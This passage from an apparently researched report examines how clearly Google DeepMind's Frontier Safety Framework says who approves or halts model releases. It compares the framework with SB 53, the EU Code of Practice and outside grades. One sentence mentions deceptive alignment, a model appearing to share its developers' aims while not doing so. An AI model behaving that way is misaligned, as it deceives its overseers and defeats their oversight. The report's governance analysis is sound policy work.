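The Gemini 4 Argon report is far longer. The headings in roughly its first 90 pages cover safeguards, trusted access, misuse, loss of control and alignment, but not governance or approval. The text may still name a decision-maker, since the Gemini 3 Pro report covered that model's approval in a single sentence at the end.

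### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, requires large developers, including Google, to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its risk processes, but it doesn't have to name the company's committees. Companies must follow what they publish and can be fined if they don't. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the text vague, because a company that names a council could be fined for bypassing it.

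The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Google signed it in 2025. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for managing them, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking that it is adequate. They also agree to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These terms are similar to commitment VI but more specific. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary, so Google may have told European regulators more about its decision-makers than it has published.

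The governance section of version 3.1 resembles both sets of rules. Its reference to a structure that ensures implementation of the Framework's processes is close to the language of SB 53, and its phrase about responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" is close to the Code's. Google DeepMind also cites Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework as a reference point. The version history gives no reason for the new section, but the wording is consistent with an attempt to address both sets of rules in a few sentences.

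Other companies have written more on the subject. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on allocating responsibility for risk management and another on how the company approves changes to the framework.

A governance section could be specific and still short. For example, Google could write that the ASC approves response plans, the Launch Review forum decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the RSC can take an objection to Google's chief executive. These assignments are hypothetical, and Google may have good reasons to prefer others. But if Google published something like them, an outsider could ask whether the ASC had approved the plan for a particular model, and a journalist or regulator could find out if it hadn't.

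## How outside assessors have judged Google's governance

Most outside assessors of Google's safety governance complain that Google hasn't made clear who can stop a release. They worked mainly from Google's own documents, so their grades measure how well Google has described its governance more than how well it works.

### Grades for the published rules

The Seoul Commitment Tracker is the assessment most directly tied to the Seoul pledge. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, released it after the 10 February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge. Six companies got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, so Google got a B- or lower.

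The announcement credits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers, including the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. It criticises the risk thresholds of all the companies as vague and incomplete.

These judgments are about the content of safety frameworks, not commitment VI. The Midas Project describes the whole pledge as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, which roughly matches commitments I to IV.

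ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises the tracker's results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. This summary repeats the tracker's results without independently assessing the companies, and it is not a finding that six companies had adequate internal governance.

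The results also date from when version 2.0 of the Framework was in force. That version carried a disclaimer that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text has no exception for companies whose competitors do less. Under the disclaimer, Google could have assigned every role properly and still decided not to follow the protocols.

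A more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Scores are low partly because the standard is very demanding, since even that company would earn little more than half the marks. But a typical company could triple its score without inventing anything, so the difficulty of the subject is a poor excuse for scoring so low.

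The study's main criticism is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept them. For example, almost any group of managers could count as Google's "appropriate governance function", so an outsider could hardly ever show that a release had bypassed it.

### Who can stop a release

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded nine companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Google DeepMind answered the survey and came third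 with a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

The evidence closest to commitment VI falls under "risk governance", which covers who owns each risk and whether anyone independent oversees the process. Risk governance is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks area, where Google also got a C. On the institute's grading scale, a C means a basic framework that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail", while a B requires defined thresholds and oversight.

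The panel criticized Google for lacking clear decision-making authority and having no internal or external audit mechanism. The institute recommended that Google fix both problems and appoint an executive risk officer. It said it was still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

That last point sets a higher bar than commitment VI, which doesn't require anyone to have a veto over the chief executive, but it is reasonable to want to know. The panel criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, yet it still gave OpenAI's framework a C+, slightly better than Google's grade. Outsiders at least know who has the final say at OpenAI, but they can't tell whether Google has the same arrangement or a better one.

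Even careful assessors have had trouble telling which of Google's rules are current. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google a C+ for its framework. The institute's evidence sheet on risk governance headed Google's column "Frontier Safety Framework (3.0)", but under decision-making and oversight it listed the councils from version 2.0, which Google had dropped two months earlier. One row also split the Responsibility and Safety Council into two bodies.

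The sheet marked these entries "[Version 2.0]", so a careful reader could have spotted the problem, but the panel may still have credited Google with more identifiable governance than its current rules contained. Google's framework grade fell to a C in the next edition, which used version 3.1. The missing names could have contributed, but the panel had other complaints.

The same sheet shows that some competitors had disclosed much more by then. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions, which then went to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, a board committee could reverse management's decisions. For Google, the sheet recorded that auditing was mentioned only as an example of a safeguard, and it listed no internal channel for reporting concerns. It set Google's entry beside the European Union's standard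 on giving risk staff enough people, money and computing power, but the entry contained nothing about resources, so the panel had little basis in this evidence for judging that part of commitment VI.

A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reached a similar view of version 3.1 without grading it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes real changes to the risk rules, including security measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, but calls the governance section "thin". This is evidence that Google can improve its rules on risk while adding very little about who applies them.

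*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under the AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing", on the grounds that companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. It covers the Seoul commitments and Google's Framework, but judges them together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Its main example of failure is OpenAI's decision to dissolve a safety team in 2024, so it offers little evidence about Google in particular.

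The rating also leaves out the fines Google now risks under California's SB 53. These fines make Google more accountable for what it reports about itself than it was in 2024, although a regulator would find it difficult to enforce a rule that doesn't name who makes the decision.

### What the governance grade measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades "Governance & Accountability" as a separate area. Google got a D there in summer 2025 and a C- in the winter and summer editions that followed. The grade mostly measures things outside commitment VI, and none of its four indicators covers who approves a model. Three are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

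The index tracks the Seoul commitments as only one of ten indicators in its information-sharing area, where Google got a B-. It describes this indicator as measuring adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks. A company could meet that description by publishing a good framework, regardless of what happened inside the company afterwards.

Whistleblowing is indirectly relevant to commitment VI because the escalation procedures in version 3.1 of the Framework work only if employees are willing to use them. According to the summer index, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

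### The dispute over pausing

The summer panel also accused Google of backtracking. One reviewer said Google had "effectively voided" the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its Framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers made similar criticisms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and described the changes as "moving the goalposts".

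The reviewers are right that Google's wording has weakened, but "voided" overstates the change, since even version 1.0 let Google choose a different response. The change affects commitment VI because whoever is responsible for keeping commitment IV may need the authority to stop a project, and the current Framework doesn't expressly give anyone that authority.

The Future of Life Institute, which runs the index, is an advocacy group as well as an assessor. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the summer edition came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The outside panel gives the grades, which limits the institute's influence over them, but the institute chooses the panel and the indicators.

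### Why the grades are not comparable

| Assessment | What it covers | Google's grade | Framework version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker, February 2025 | Content of safety frameworks | B- or lower | 2.0 |
| AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety framework | C+ | 3.0, with councils from 2.0 |
| AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | C- | Not the main evidence |
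| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Safety framework | C | 3.1 |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | C- | Not the main evidence |

The grades of B- and C do not show a trend, because the tracker and the index measured different things and Google changed its Framework between assessments. Small changes within the index also mean little. Google's overall score went from 2.08 to 2.01 between winter and summer, but the institute added two indicators and a new panel member in that time.

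The percentages in the December 2025 study don't convert into letter grades either. A panellist who gives a C judges a whole framework against a short description. The study adds up marks on 65 criteria, so a framework that covers most subjects briefly could get a passable letter grade and a very low percentage.

The assessors agree that Google's decision-making is unclear. Their agreement is more informative than any of the grades, but it is weaker evidence than several independent confirmations would be, because they largely read the same documents. The Future of Life Institute also used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks, when assessing that area. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

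### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, so critics could judge its conduct as well as its documents. The card it published later didn't at first mention testing by outsiders.

On 28 April Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers", according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from a group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI. The card didn't identify the testers. PauseAI found that the technical reports Google published over the next two months didn't name them either, or state whether any government had taken part.

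Replying to the British lawmakers' open letter in August, Google cited testing by the UK AI Security Institute. But it confirmed to Time magazine that the institute had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Both statements can be true, because the institute could have tested the model after launch, but those findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

PauseAI made two accusations. The first was that Google had violated the "spirit" of commitment I by publishing its safety report so late and leaving out external testing. The obvious defence is that the Seoul text sets no deadline. Companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities", but not to do so on the day of release. The three-week delay was annoying for anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it didn't break the commitment.

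The lack of early access for the UK institute is a more serious concern, but it isn't a clear breach either. Under the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Its examples of outside evaluators include independent testers and a company's home government, which for Google is not the British one. Google could have used private testers before the release and still kept commitment I.

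PauseAI's second accusation is better founded. The group argued that Google had explicitly violated commitment VIII by not stating whether governments were involved in its safety testing, even when reporters asked. Commitment VIII lets a company say that governments played no part, but it isn't clear that the company may decline to answer. Google partly answered the question in August, more than four months after the release.

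Neither accusation mentions commitment VI, and the late model card is only weak evidence about whether Google met it. Google could have tested the model thoroughly, had the right people approve it, and then been slow to write up the results.

Other explanations would count against Google on commitment VI. Google might have released the model before the evaluators finished their work, and so without a proper assessment. Or it might have had too few evaluators to test the model and document it at the same time, which would be a problem of resources. A dated internal record of the assessment and the approval would settle most of this. Without one, the delay is a reason to ask about Google's governance, but not much of a basis for judging it.

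The question matters more for this model than for most because its cyber alert meant a governance body should have approved a response plan. The lawmakers' complaint would have been much more relevant to commitment VI if they had asked which body approved the plan, and when.

### Criticism from staff

Google DeepMind's employees see things that outside assessors can't, but much of their public criticism has been about military work. The summer index describes Google DeepMind as one of several companies that gradually reversed bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026.

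The index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind's record on whistleblowing was inconsistent with its policy, citing "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts". The complaints are allegations, and dissent over a contract doesn't show that managers punished anyone for raising a safety problem. But employees who believe that objecting will damage their careers may also keep quiet about a bad test result.

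Military contracts are mostly outside commitment VI, because a company could sign a contract that many of its employees consider immoral and still have clear roles and enough staff for its weapons tests. The contracts are a more direct test of how the Responsibility and Safety Council applies Google's AI Principles.

The reviewers also saw a gap between the public statements of Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, and Google's political conduct. They called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". This criticism concerns lobbying, not release decisions, but the laboratory's leaders don't control everything Google does. So an outsider who trusted Hassabis's statements about safety would still need to know whether he could make the rest of the company act on them.

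In August 2026, staff objected to moving the responsibility team into global affairs, and their objections relate more closely to commitment VI. Evidence collection for the summer index ended in June, so its grades don't reflect the move.
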